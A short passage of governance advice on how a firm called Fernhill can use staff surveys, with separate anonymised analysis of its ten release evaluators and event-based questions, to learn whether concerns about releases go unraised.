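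A survey can reveal fear or ignorance that doesn't appear in the records, but it can't show whether staff's concerns are right or whether managers act on them. Overall percentages can also mislead. If 95% of Fernhill's 600 staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, the other 30 could include all ten evaluators. If only 60% of staff reply and 95% of those say they are comfortable, that is just 57% of the workforce, and the most frightened may be among those who didn't reply.

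Fernhill should therefore look at the evaluators' answers separately. In a team of ten, managers could guess who wrote what, so an outside firm should hold the replies and report only broad results to the risk committee. People can easily answer yes to "Are you comfortable raising concerns?" out of politeness, so the survey should also ask about events, for example "In the past year, did you have a serious concern about a release that you did not raise?" If four of the ten evaluators answer yes to that question after a year without overrides, the committee has good reason to think that there were none because evaluators kept quiet, and it should reopen that year's release decisions.
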